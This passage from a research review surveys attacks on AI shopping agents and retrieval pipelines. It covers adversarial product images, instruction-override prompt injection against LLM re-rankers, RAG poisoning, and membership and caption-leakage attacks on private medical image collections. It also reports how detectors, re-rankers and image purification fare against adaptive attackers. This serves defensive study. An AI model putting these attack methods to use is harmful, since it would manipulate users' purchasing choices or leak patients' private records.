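Seip and Hein also ran two earlier black-box attacks in their shop, and neither beat the baseline of 20.7%. AgentAttack, which uses four CLIP models to add concepts such as "well-designed T-shirt" to a photograph, averaged 19.7%, and TRAP averaged 17.6%.

Kang, Yeon and Singh (2025) reported in *TRAP* a 100% success rate against three open models, including LLaVA-34B and Gemma 3. TRAP moves a picture's CLIP embedding towards a flattering description, then redraws the picture with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It sets no limit on how much the pixels can change. The attacker also has the competing images and can query the target model repeatedly.

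The two TRAP results measure different things. According to Seip and Hein, the original test joined four images into a strip, generated the three competitors from the same description as the target, and asked the model for a letter from A to D. TRAP's procedure stops once the model picks the target image at least as often as chance, which is 25% with four images, so its 100% success rate may not mean that the model picked the image in every comparison. In the mock shop, the redrawn products competed with real photographs and often looked unnatural, which may be why agents chose them less often than the originals.

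Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, found that VLMs answering by letter when choosing from pictures of shop shelves favour the letter A and certain positions. Shuffling the images balances out these biases on average, but answering with a letter still tests less of an agent's task than reading a page and clicking on it.

The table compares the image attacks on choices.

| Study | What the model received | Items | Task | Result for image changes |
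|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seip and Hein, PRAC | full shop page | 5 | any suitable product | 83.7% white-box, near baseline on commercial models |
| Kang and colleagues, TRAP | set of images | 4 in the reported set-up | most desirable image | 100%, with a stopping point at chance |
| Zhang and colleagues | two watch photographs | 2 | better watch | all six models switched, one pair |
| Zhang and colleagues | Amazon screenshot | results page | recommend a watch | one demonstration |
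| Jiang and colleagues, CPS | page and extracted text | 8 | any suitable item | GPT-4.1 from 11.8% to 18.8% |
| Qian and Kang, PriceBlind | shop page | 2 | cheapest item | 35% to 41% on commercial models |

Jiang and colleagues also tested AgentAttack, and the agent selected the target in 10% to 20% of rounds, around their chance level of 12.5%. The two studies therefore agree that this method has little effect on a page of suitable products, which resolves much of the disagreement. Seip and Hein found poor transfer to commercial models for PRAC's attention objective, using attacks prepared on three open models. They did not test the image attacks from CPS or from Zhang and colleagues, which use different targets and, for CPS, many more encoders.

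The difference probably comes more from the goal than from the method. Jiang and colleagues made GPT-4o mistake one object for another, such as an apple for an orange, 65.8% of the time, but their image changes raised the rate at which GPT-4.1 chose a product by only seven percentage points. Although the models differ, the gap suggests that changing what a VLM recognises is much easier than changing how it ranks products. In the watch demonstration, what the VLM recognised determined its choice because a Rolex is plainly worth more than a G-Shock, but no such change in recognition determines the choice among five T-shirts that all fit the request.

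Image size probably matters too. Qwen3-VL divides a page into squares of 32 by 32 pixels, so a photograph in PRAC's shop supplies only about 34 of roughly 510 visual tokens. The remaining tokens cover the rest of the page, including other products and readable names that may contradict the altered picture. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model they tested. It worked only after they altered the text area as well, and a marketplace seller cannot alter the pixels of the shop's own text. The Atlas demonstration shows that an attack using a small photograph can still succeed, but measuring its success rate would require testing many products, positions and competitors, as PRAC did.

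## How many attacks survive every stage of a text pipeline

The experiments in this section use only text, but some of them measure each stage of a pipeline separately, which shows where an attack fails. The closest equivalent with images is *MM-PoisonRAG*, in which Ha and colleagues measured how often a poisoned pair reached the answering model, with and without re-ranking. They did not report how often the pair entered the candidate list, so a failed attack could have stopped at either stage.

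### Three measures for one altered product

In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin and colleagues tested seven attacks on their text-only shopping assistant, which re-ranks ten Amazon products, keeps five and recommends three. Qwen3-8B, an open language model from Alibaba, did the listwise re-ranking and the answering. They ran each test with two retrievers: BM25, which scores matching words, and a dense retriever, which compares embeddings.

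For each query, the attacker altered the text of one product that the re-ranker had previously placed sixth or tenth. Only the top five go forward, so neither product would have reached the answering model without an attack. Yin and colleagues then measured three things:

- **Retrieval survival** is the share of altered products that still enter the retriever's top ten.
- **Re-ranker exposure** is the share that the re-ranker places in its top five.
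- **Final success** is the share that the answering model recommends.

Each measure counts only products that passed the previous stage, so the count cannot rise from one stage to the next. In the end-to-end test, the system indexes the altered text and searches again, so the attacker's edit can push the product off the list. The frozen-list test skips the indexing and the new search.

The instruction override attack adds a fixed passage with an instruction to treat the product as the most relevant. Three others use a language model to write the added text. CORE-reason writes something like a buying guide, CORE-review imitates a customer review, and TAP revises its promotional demands after each response from the target system. The remaining three, StealthRank, RAF and STS, use gradients to choose individual words.

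The table gives the results for products that started in tenth place, averaged over the two retrievers.

| Attack | Retrieval survival | Re-ranker exposure | Final success, end-to-end | Final success, frozen list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-reason | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| CORE-review | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% | 55.0% |
| TAP | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% | 56.8% |
| Instruction override | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 43.5% |
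| RAF | 76.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| StealthRank | 76.8% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| STS | 71.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 1.3% |

On average, about a fifth of the altered products never reached the re-ranker.

### Following one attack through the pipeline

CORE-reason was the most successful attack. With BM25, 182 of its 200 altered products (91.0%) entered the candidate list, 125 (62.5%) reached the re-ranker's top five, and the answering model recommended 96 (48.0%). With the dense retriever, 197 entered the candidate list, 145 reached the top five, and the model recommended 118.

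*Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search* (Qian, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses these figures to argue that researchers should measure every stage against the original 200 products. With BM25, the answering model recommended 77% of the CORE-reason products it received, but that percentage excludes the 75 products that never reached the model.

CORE-reason did slightly better end-to-end than in the frozen-list test. Its text repeats the shopper's query several times, which raises the product's retrieval score, so the edit helps at the first stage as well as later.

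Instruction override had the opposite problem. In the frozen-list test, the re-ranker placed 69% of the attacked products in the top five. But the added passage is unrelated to the shopper's query, so it dilutes the description, and about 40% of the products dropped out at retrieval. That loss alone would have reduced exposure to about 41%, but exposure fell to 20.5%. Yin and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but one possible reason is that the frozen-list test always kept the product in tenth place, where the re-ranker was most susceptible to this attack.

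The paper concludes that earlier frozen-list tests substantially overstated the threat. For products that started tenth, this is true of instruction override and TAP, and average success across all seven attacks fell from 30.0% in the frozen-list test to 22.7% end-to-end. For products that started sixth, the averages were almost identical, at 32.8% and 33.1%, because the two CORE attacks gained about as much from retrieval as the others lost. A frozen-list test can therefore overstate or understate an attack's success, depending on how the edit changes the item's match with the query.

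### Re-ranking helps, and the cut-off takes some of it back

Yin and colleagues separated the effect of re-ranking from that of the cut-off by keeping the candidate list fixed and varying the later steps. Re-ranking the ten products and passing all of them on raised final success by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with no re-ranking. Passing on only the top five then lowered it by 4.6 points. These figures exclude any losses at retrieval.

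These averages combine very different results. Re-ranking added 25.5 points for the four attacks written in ordinary language and 4.5 for the three gradient-based ones. TAP lost 17 points at the cut-off, because the re-ranker often moved its products up but not into the top five. The cut-off made almost no difference to instruction override, which usually either reached the top five or failed altogether.

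Part of the gain from re-ranking may come from the order of the products in each prompt. The re-ranker ranked attacked products higher when they were near the end of its input, while the answering model chose them more often when they were near the start. When Yin and colleagues moved the instruction-override products from sixth to tenth place in the re-ranker's input, the share it ranked in the top three rose from 31% to 66%. The same move in the answering model's input reduced CORE-review's success from 40% to 30%. So when the re-ranker moves an attacked product from the bottom of the list to the top, the answering model is more likely to choose it.

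Qwen3-8B was both the re-ranker and the answering model, so text that influenced the re-ranking was likely to influence the answer too. Yin and colleagues chose this model partly because earlier work had found it vulnerable. A pipeline with two unrelated models might give different results.

### Gradient-based attacks were already weak

All three gradient-based attacks succeeded 2% of the time or less on average in the full pipeline. They had succeeded only 0.5% to 2.5% of the time in the frozen-list test, so the other stages could lower their success rates only slightly, although Yin and colleagues describe the result as a collapse.

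RAF looked much stronger in the study that introduced it. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four open models lists of products in random order. An unaltered product should average rank 5.5, and RAF improved this to between 2.4 and 5.3, depending on the model and product type. Raising a product's average rank is easier than moving it from last place into the top three, and the two studies also used different models and products.

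The other two attacks may have done badly because their developers had always put the target product last in the prompt. With the order shuffled in the same experiments, STS products averaged between 5.6 and 6.9, no better than unaltered ones, and StealthRank ranged from 4.3 to 7.3. RAF also had little effect on a stronger commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, where text prepared on Llama-3.1-8B gave an average rank of 5.76.

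### The re-ranker as a filter

Other studies found that re-ranking removes many poisoned items. The attacks in these studies plant a false passage in a collection to make an answering model repeat a false claim, rather than to promote a product.

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three earlier attacks on general-knowledge questions. The attacks produced the false answer 84% to 96% of the time when the system had only a retriever and an answering model, but 12% to 37% of the time when it also split documents into short chunks and re-ranked them. Nie and colleagues added both steps at once, so the drop cannot be attributed to re-ranking alone.

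Chunking probably explains much of it. The earlier attacks were prepared on whole documents, and splitting a document scatters the words that made it match the query. With chunks of 128 characters, the best chunk typically kept 30% to 34% of the document's original similarity score. The re-ranker then received fragments that often did not answer the question.

Nie and colleagues designed an attack, CRCP, for this pipeline. It generates passages that each answer the question on their own, and tests them with different chunk boundaries while raising their scores from both a retriever and a re-ranker. Its success rate stayed above 88% in the main tests of the full pipeline. In one ablation with GPT-4o as the answering model, the success rate fell from 92.2% to 55.8% without the re-ranker objective, and to 14.2% with the retriever objective alone. A re-ranker may therefore offer little protection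 against attackers who prepare for it, even though it greatly reduces the success of those who don't.

The attacker in this test could practise on similar open models but did not have the target's weights. CRCP's success rate also fell, to between 70% and 77%, when the system embedded the whole document before dividing it into 128-character chunks. That was still far above the success rates of the earlier attacks in the main test.

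### How much an adaptive attack recovers

*SilentRetrieval* measures the effect of re-ranking more cleanly, because it tests the same attack with and without a re-ranker and changes nothing else. The attack starts from the passage that ranks first for a question. It replaces some words to keep the passage close to the query, then adds a sentence in the same style that contains the false claim. The main tests used a collection of 361,000 passages, with one poisoned passage for each question.

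The defender's re-ranker was small, with 22 million parameters. The adaptive version of the attack includes a re-ranker's score in its objective:

$$d^* = \arg\max_d\ \lambda_1 s_{\text{ret}}(q,d) + \lambda_2 s_{\text{rank}}(q,d) - \lambda_3 \max\big(0,\ \text{PPL}(d)-\tau\big)$$

s<sub>ret</sub> and s<sub>rank</sub> are the scores from the retriever and the re-ranker for question q and passage d. PPL is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the wording a low probability. The last term penalises a passage only if its perplexity exceeds the threshold τ, so the attack can make the passage somewhat less fluent to improve its rank, but the passage must stay readable.

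| Set-up | Poisoned passage in the top ten | False answer given |
|---|---|---|
| No re-ranker | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| Re-ranker, original attack | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Re-ranker, adaptive attack | 79.4% | 51.2% |

The adaptive attack recovered a little over half of the loss in retrieval and about two-fifths of the loss in final success. This test favoured the attacker, who used a re-ranker from the same family as the defender's. Larger re-rankers filtered out more of the original attack. Models with 33 million and 220 million parameters reduced its top-ten rate to 68.9% and 68.4%, but the adaptive attack was tested only against the smallest re-ranker.

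Attacks were also less successful in a larger collection. Without a re-ranker, the top-ten rate fell from 86.4% with 100,000 passages to 74.2% in a sampled test with 21 million. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) also found that attacks became less effective in expanded collections.

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, presented at ICML 2026, reaches a similar conclusion across several datasets, language models and re-rankers. Re-ranking greatly weakened earlier attacks, but a new attack got past it using convincing false documents with very small changes to their wording. This attack could still work with a single planted document.

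A re-ranker may help detect poisoned passages even when its ranking is wrong. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) uses the re-ranker's internal activations to detect these passages, rather than relying only on its final score.

These results do not contradict the 16.5-point gain for attackers in the product-search test. *SilentRetrieval* used small re-rankers that only produce a relevance score, whereas Yin and colleagues used a general language model that also follows instructions. Some of the product attacks exploited that ability.

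### Larger rankers are often easier to instruct

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, measured this weakness in models of different types and sizes. They gave each model small sets of passages, added an instruction to a passage it had not chosen, and checked whether it then chose that passage. One kind of instruction told the model which passage to pick, and the other redefined relevance so that the altered passage would qualify.

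When the models ordered four passages and the instruction redefined relevance, the altered passage came first at these rates:

| Model | Parameters | Altered passage ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 18.1% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 37.9% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 97.1% |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 97.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 92.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 99.9% |
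| GPT-4.1 mini | not published | 99.8% |

Larger models tend to follow instructions better, including an attacker's. One exception is the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which obeyed a direct instruction in 99.9% of pairwise comparisons, more often than any larger Qwen3 model.

The older Flan-T5 models were much more resistant. In pairwise comparisons and when choosing one passage from four, the attacks succeeded only about 3% of the time on average, compared with 56% and 70% for the two Qwen3 models closest in size. Flan-T5 has an encoder that processes the whole input in both directions before a decoder writes the answer. Most current language models have only a decoder, which processes text from left to right. Yin and colleagues suggest this difference explains the resistance, but Flan-T5 also differs in its training, and they did not separate the effects of architecture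 and training.

Flan-T5 ranked passages well and still resisted the attack. In a test that re-ranked 100 passages, the three-billion-parameter version scored an nDCG@10 of 0.695 before the attack and between 0.691 and 0.714 after it. Qwen3-14B fell from 0.746 to an average of 0.193, far below the 0.506 that BM25 achieved without a re-ranker. This test put an instruction in every irrelevant passage, so it represents a collection full of attackers rather than a single dishonest seller.

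The end-to-end test used Qwen3-8B, one of the less susceptible models when ordering a list. A larger re-ranker might have promoted more of the instruction-override products that survived retrieval, but it could not have recovered the 40% that retrieval had dropped.

### Detecting the added text

Yin and colleagues also tried to detect the seven product attacks with Prompt Guard, a small Meta model built to flag injected instructions. The original version caught instruction override and STS but missed nearly all the CORE and TAP texts, which include the three most successful attacks. After fine-tuning on altered and clean products from 104 queries, it detected all seven types.

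*Can It Reach the Generator?* reports an F1 score of 97.3% for the detector in its introduction. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In the detailed results, the score was 96.9% when half the products were altered and 81.2% when about one in ten was altered, a proportion closer to what a re-ranker would receive. At that lower proportion, about 29% of the alarms were false.

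Attacks would probably be much rarer in a whole catalogue than in the test set. The reported scores imply that the detector flags roughly 4% of clean products. If one product in a thousand were altered, the detector would raise about 40 false alarms for every correct one. The test used new queries but the same attack types as the training data, so the scores do not measure how well the detector would catch an attack written to avoid it.

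### What should hold for images

An edit's effect on retrieval should matter for images too, since a system that searches by image embedding has to embed the altered photograph again. But the survival rates will not transfer, because a pixel pattern affects an image embedding differently from how an added paragraph affects a text score.

The failure of gradient-based attacks is the result least likely to carry over to images, because pixels, unlike words, can change in small steps. Seip and Hein's gradient-based attack on product photographs usually succeeded with white-box access, although only in a frozen-list test. Attackers can also optimise an image for the retriever and the re-ranker together, as Ha and colleagues did.

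Re-ranking also had mixed effects in Ha and colleagues' image tests, where it helped false pairs that were convincing but hindered those prepared only for the retriever. Adaptive attacks should also recover some of their success against image re-rankers, but how much is unknown.

Instructions in a caption or photograph are a risk wherever a VLM can read them. The size trend may not hold for text inside pictures, because the model first has to read the text and the rest of the image competes with it. A visible label with a request to be chosen had no effect on one of the agents Seip and Hein tested. A detector trained on product descriptions could check captions and text extracted from images, but it would miss pixel patterns that contain no words.

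## Finding out what a private image collection contains

A user who cannot change a collection may still be able to learn what is in it. Suppose a hospital connects a VLM to its past scans and notes so that doctors can compare a new scan with similar cases. Someone with a copy of a patient's scan could try to find out whether the hospital holds it and what the notes say. An artist could use the same method to check whether a company has stored one of their pictures without permission.

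*Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?* (Al-Lawati and Wang, 2026) tested whether an attacker could find out if an image was stored and extract its caption, using a pipeline with a retriever, a re-ranker and an answering VLM. Re-ranking reduced caption leakage, mainly because it often discarded the item the attacker wanted. It gave almost no protection against finding out whether an image was stored.

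### How the two attacks work

The attacker submits an image with a text prompt and sees only the written reply. CLIP finds the 20 stored images nearest to the submitted one, and a re-ranker from Jina AI keeps five of them. The VLM then receives those five with the attacker's image and prompt.

In membership inference, the attacker submits an image and asks whether any retrieved image is the same, allowing for edits, and the VLM answers yes or no. *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?* (2024) introduced this kind of direct question for text collections. In caption retrieval, the attacker already knows that the image is stored and asks for its caption word for word.

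The re-ranker compared the submitted image with each candidate image in the membership inference experiment, and with each candidate's caption in the caption retrieval experiment.

Al-Lawati and Wang used four public datasets in place of private collections. ROCOv2 contains radiology images, Conceptual Captions contains general web images, MRAG-Bench contains images of similar objects from different viewpoints, and the fourth contains Pokémon drawings. They added half of the test images to each collection and left the other half out. The main tests used three open VLMs with seven or eight billion parameters.

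### Detecting a stored image

The table shows the membership results for exact copies. The ranges cover the three VLMs.

| Collection | Images in it | Stored images detected | "Yes" answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web images | 2,500 | 90–100% | 98–100% |
| Radiology | 2,500 | 81–91% | 99–100% |
| MRAG-Bench | 832 | 94–99% | 82–99% |
| Pokémon | 633 | 100% | 83–99% |

The attack worked least well with InternVL3.5 on collections with many similar pictures. On MRAG-Bench, it wrongly identified about 22% of the absent images as stored. Half of the test images were stored, so 82% of its positive identifications were correct. If only one submitted image in a hundred were stored, that figure would fall to about 4%. False alarms were much rarer for radiology, at no more than 0.7% of absent images.

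More capable models leaked more. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 90% of the stored radiology images, compared with 81% for the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL detected almost none but still returned the exact caption for 30.5% of radiology images. So an operator can't conclude from a failed membership test that the collection is safe.

### When the stored copy has been altered

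Operators may crop or edit images before storing them. Al-Lawati and Wang altered the stored copies in six ways while the attacker submitted the originals. The changes were cropping, greyscale, blurring, noise, covering a small patch, and rotation, which turned images by 90 degrees or flipped them. Rotation was the most effective change against membership inference on web images, with an average F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.96 for the least effective change. It was also the most effective against caption retrieval on radiology images, where it cut exact matches by up to 72%.

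Rotation mainly disrupted the VLM, not the retriever. In a test on Pokémon drawings, the rotated copy still reached the VLM for 91.5% of stored images. Qwen2.5-VL recognised only 45% of the stored images, but InternVL3.5 recognised 83%, so changing the VLM could remove much of the protection.

An attacker can also prepare for such changes. In *MrM*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2025) assumed that the operator had flipped, cropped or blurred the stored images, or removed their colour. Their attacker submitted copies altered in the same ways, and the attack remained effective against all four.

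### What re-ranking did to caption leakage

Al-Lawati and Wang repeated caption retrieval without the re-ranker on two collections, using exact copies and still passing five image-caption pairs to the VLM.

| Collection | Result | Without re-ranking | With re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | right pair reached the VLM | 100% | 59.7% |
| Radiology | exact caption from Qwen2.5-VL | 78.3% | 45.1% |
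| Radiology | exact caption from Cosmos-Reason1 | 54.0% | 37.5% |
| Radiology | exact caption from InternVL3.5 | 66.7% | 41.0% |
| Web images | right pair reached the VLM | 100% | 89.2% |
| Web images | exact caption from Qwen2.5-VL | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Web images | exact caption from Cosmos-Reason1 | 45.7% | 47.0% |
| Web images | exact caption from InternVL3.5 | 88.3% | 74.7% |

CLIP compares images with images, so an exact copy matches perfectly and easily reaches the top five. The re-ranker then scores the candidates by their captions. A radiology caption may name a finding that is hard to recognise in the scan, or describe several similar scans equally well, so the right pair can score below others and drop out. The re-ranker still did better than picking five of 20 candidates at random, which would have kept the right pair 25% of the time.

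Web captions describe their pictures more directly, so fewer of the right pairs dropped out. Al-Lawati and Wang call the results with and without re-ranking comparable on this collection, but leakage with re-ranking was 8 percentage points lower for Qwen2.5-VL and 14 points lower for InternVL3.5.

Re-ranking did not make the VLM any less willing to copy a caption. The chance of a leak is roughly the product of two factors:

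$$P(\text{leak}) \approx P\big(x \in R_k(q)\big) \times P\big(\text{copy} \mid x \in R_k(q)\big)$$

Here x is the stored pair, q is the submitted image and R<sub>k</sub>(q) is the set of pairs that the VLM receives. On radiology images, Qwen2.5-VL copied the right caption 78.3% of the time when it always received the pair. Multiplying this by the 59.7% of pairs that survived re-ranking gives 46.7%, close to the measured 45.1%, so the loss of pairs explains nearly all of the reduction. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar product rule for text systems, where total leakage was close to retrieval coverage multiplied by the rate at which prompts made the model reveal text.

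Al-Lawati and Wang did not run membership inference without re-ranking, but removing that step could hardly have helped the attacker, because the stored image reached the VLM at least 99.5% of the time with image-to-image re-ranking. The type of comparison matters more than the presence of a re-ranker. Comparing images with images would probably have kept the right pair in the caption test too, and comparing images with captions might have made membership inference harder, but the study tested neither combination.

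### Passing more pairs to the model

Al-Lawati and Wang also varied the cut-off for caption retrieval on radiology images. At a cut-off of 20, every candidate went to the VLM, so the re-ranker could only change their order.

| Pairs passed on | Right pair reached the VLM | Qwen2.5-VL | Cosmos-Reason1 | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.7% | 45.1% | 37.5% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 79.5% | 58.1% | 44.9% | 41.9% |
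| 20 | 100% | 70.2% | 42.3% | 33.8% |

Only Qwen2.5-VL showed the consistent increase in leakage that the study describes. The other two models returned fewer exact captions with 20 pairs than with 10. More pairs make it more likely that the prompt contains the right caption, but they also give the model more captions to confuse it with. Membership inference changed little with the cut-off.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in *Beyond Text* when they tried to make a system reproduce its stored images. Retrieving four images instead of one barely increased the number of successful copies, because the model usually returned one image or blended several.

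### Why the protection is a by-product

The re-ranker protected captions by making retrieval errors. For about 40% of the radiology images, a doctor who submitted a stored scan to find its notes would also fail to get the right pair into the prompt. This is the only loss of accuracy that Al-Lawati and Wang measured. They did not test how re-ranking affected answers to ordinary medical questions, for which other retrieved cases might be just as useful.

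The protection is also uneven, because an image with an accurate, distinctive caption is more likely to remain after re-ranking. Careful captioning could therefore increase the risk, as could a better re-ranker, which would discard fewer correct pairs.

An answer can still contain private text when the system loses the right image-caption pair. Al-Lawati and Wang found that the VLM often copied the caption of another retrieved image instead, which in a hospital could reveal a different patient's notes. The exact-match score counts such an answer as a failed attack, so it understates the total leakage.

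Evidence from text systems also suggests that operators shouldn't rely on re-ranking for privacy. Zhang, Dong and colleagues found only small, statistically insignificant changes in leakage when they added a re-ranker. Summarising the retrieved text reduced leakage much more but also made answers less faithful to the sources.

### Attacks with less information or a less obvious question

Directly asking whether an image is stored makes the attacker's purpose fairly clear. MrM hides that purpose better by covering an object in the image and asking the system to identify it. If the original is stored, the VLM can find the answer in the retrieved copy. The attacker repeats this for several objects and counts how many attempts the system needs.

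Yang, Yin and colleagues tested MrM on eight commercial VLMs, each connected to a collection of 5,000 photographs and instructed not to reveal the collection's contents. They measured the AUC, the chance that the attack scores a randomly chosen stored image above an absent one, which is 50% for guessing. MrM's AUC ranged from 74% to 85%, compared with 52% to 72% for asking the VLMs directly.

Some systems accept only text queries, so an attacker can't query with the target image. In *ImageAuditor*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated text whose embedding was close to the target image's, then compared the system's output with that image. In a system that generates pictures from retrieved examples, four queries per image gave an AUC of 87% to 91% on three datasets. The collection held about 259,000 images, and making it larger had little effect. In the main tests, the attacker had access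 to the retriever's embedding model. With weaker substitute models, the AUC fell to about 75%. The paper presents the method as a copyright check, but it could expose private images.

An attacker may not need a copy of the stored image. *Walking the Embedding Space* (Jica, Verberne and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed radiology images and other stored pictures by querying systems that return images and using earlier outputs to choose new queries.

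### Refusals and privacy guarantees

Al-Lawati and Wang first told the VLMs to refuse questions about the retrieved examples, but none did. This defence worked better in MrM, where a warning made direct questions much less effective. The difference may come from the models, as MrM used commercial VLMs while Al-Lawati and Wang used small open ones.

Al-Lawati and Wang then had five other language models screen the prompts. GPT-5.2 and Llama Guard 4 flagged the caption request, GPT-5.1 gave mixed results, and GPT-4o and Qwen3Guard missed it. None flagged the membership question, which resembles an ordinary request to compare pictures. The study did not measure how many legitimate prompts the screening would block.

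Putting the submitted image before the retrieved ones in the prompt reduced membership leakage, especially for Qwen2.5-VL and Cosmos-Reason1. This change takes almost no effort to implement, but Al-Lawati and Wang did not check whether it made ordinary answers worse.

Some defences for text systems target membership inference directly. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that looks for queries unusually similar to one stored document and hides that document from the model. A query containing an exact copy of a stored image should stand out in a similar way, but so would a doctor's legitimate search for the same scan. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) reports that detectors based on similarity or a language model either missed its text attack or raised too many false alarms.

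*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) proposes a formal guarantee based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one document can affect the output. For two collections D and D′ that differ by one document, and any set of possible answers S, it requires:

$$P\big(M(q,D) \in S\big) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P\big(M(q,D') \in S\big) + \delta$$

M(q, D) is the system's answer to query q. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. If δ is negligible, an ε of 1 means that storing an image can make a "yes" answer at most 2.7 times as likely. Re-ranking puts no limit on this ratio. In Al-Lawati and Wang's radiology test, Cosmos-Reason1 returned "yes" for 91% of stored images and about 0.3% of absent ones, a ratio of roughly 300.

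*Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Ngong, Reza and Near, 2026) measures how much accuracy a VLM loses when differential privacy protects the example images it learns from, though without retrieval. With ε set to 1, the model scored 50% on a benchmark of questions about photographs, compared with 55% without the privacy protection and 35% without the examples.

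## Defences at each stage and how they were tested

An operator can try to stop an altered photograph when it arrives, when an encoder processes it, or when the re-ranker compares it with other candidates. A defence may stop attackers who don't know about it but fail once they prepare for it. Adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence, therefore provide the most useful evidence, but few studies of these defences include one.

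### Cleaning images on arrival

The simplest defences disturb the attacker's pixel pattern by resizing an image, recompressing it or reducing its number of colours. Resizing, colour reduction and two cleaning methods that are more elaborate only moderately weakened *Medusa* (2025), an attack on medical systems that retrieve images and text.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, had more success with strong random changes to each image. These raised an ordinary VLM's performance under attack from near zero to about the level of hardened models, with little loss on clean images. Their attacker had the model's weights but did not know about the random changes.

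In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, published in November 2026, Lin, Guo and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the attacker's ignorance. Their test protocol, AgenticPure, compares simple cleaning with diffusion purification, which first adds random noise to the image:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x' + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,z$$

Here x′ is the uploaded image, z is random noise, and a<sub>t</sub> falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level t rises. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, then removes the noise step by step. The resulting image looks like a natural photograph and tends to lack the attacker's pattern. Adding more noise removes more of the pattern but also more of the product.

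The shop page in AgenticPure measured 960 by 540 pixels and showed five products. An agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B had to find a named product, and the attacker altered the photograph of one of the other products. Without an attack or a defence, the agent found the correct product on 93% of pages.

Diffusion models usually work on small square images, here 256 by 256 pixels, and earlier purifiers shrank the whole input to that size. Lin and colleagues instead cut the page into overlapping squares. Their main purifier was DC-4, a shortened version of an existing method called Divide-and-Conquer. With the squares, DC-4 lowered accuracy on clean shop pages by 3.0 percentage points, compared with 16.5 when it shrank the page first. On questions about text in photographs, accuracy fell by 4.0 points with the squares and 35.7 with shrinking. A purifier that shrinks its input would therefore be a poor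 choice for packaging, labels or document pages.

### What happens when the attacker knows about the cleaning

Lin and colleagues used two perturbation budgets and tested the smaller one, 8/255, mainly on photographs containing text. Under attack, the VLM correctly answered 22.8% of questions about these photographs with no defence, 57.1% with heavy JPEG compression and 87.6% with DC-4. The JPEG figure was 66.9% before the researchers added an attack prepared for compression that heavy.

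The large budget, 64/255, lets the attacker change each colour value by up to a quarter of its range. The patterns are visible, but two people identified the altered products at least as accurately as the clean ones. Some perturbations were built to survive compression, resizing, noise and blur. Without a defence, the agent chose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages under at least one of eight perturbations.

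The table shows the agent's accuracy at this budget. The unaware attacker knew the agent's model but not the defence. The adaptive attacker knew both and prepared a new perturbation for each page.

| Cleaning method | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, adaptive attacker | Pages attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% | 60 |
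| Added random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% | 60 |
| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% | 60 |
| DC-4 with more noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% | 60 |
| Diffusion, one fixed noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% | 60 |
| SSNI | 2.5 points | 45.0% | 30.0% | 20 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 point | 25.0% | 10.0% | 20 |

JPEG and DC-4 reduce accuracy on clean pages by the same amount, so the gap between them is a fair measure of what purification adds. The gap remained on 273 new pages, where DC-4 kept 83.2% and the best simple method with a similar loss on clean pages kept 44.0%. The noisier version of DC-4 looks like the better trade-off, since it lost about two more points on clean pages but gained 23 under the adaptive attack.

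A stronger attack could still lower the adaptive figures. When the researchers ran the attack three times as long on 20 pages and added a restart, DC-4 lost only 2.5 points, but the fixed noise level lost 15. DC-4 started that check at 97.5%, compared with 57.5% in the main test, so the check probably used an easier version of the attack. However, the attacker had the exact page to work with, which a marketplace seller would not have.

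Perturbation size matters as much as the attacker's knowledge, and a test with only faint perturbations would have made JPEG compression look sufficient. JPEG compression and blur kept accuracy on these pages at 95% or more against 8/255 perturbations from PRAC, the attention attack on product photographs. Accuracy was about 30% when the same settings were used against the 64/255 perturbations built to survive web processing.

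Two of the purifiers are designed to adapt to the input, but neither benefited from it. DC-4 adds extra noise where the VLM's activations are strongest, but removing this feature made no clear difference. SSNI estimates how much noise each image needs. Its estimate barely changed on photographs altered with smooth, low-frequency patterns, and a fixed noise level with the same loss of performance on clean images scored 18 points higher against the unaware attacker.

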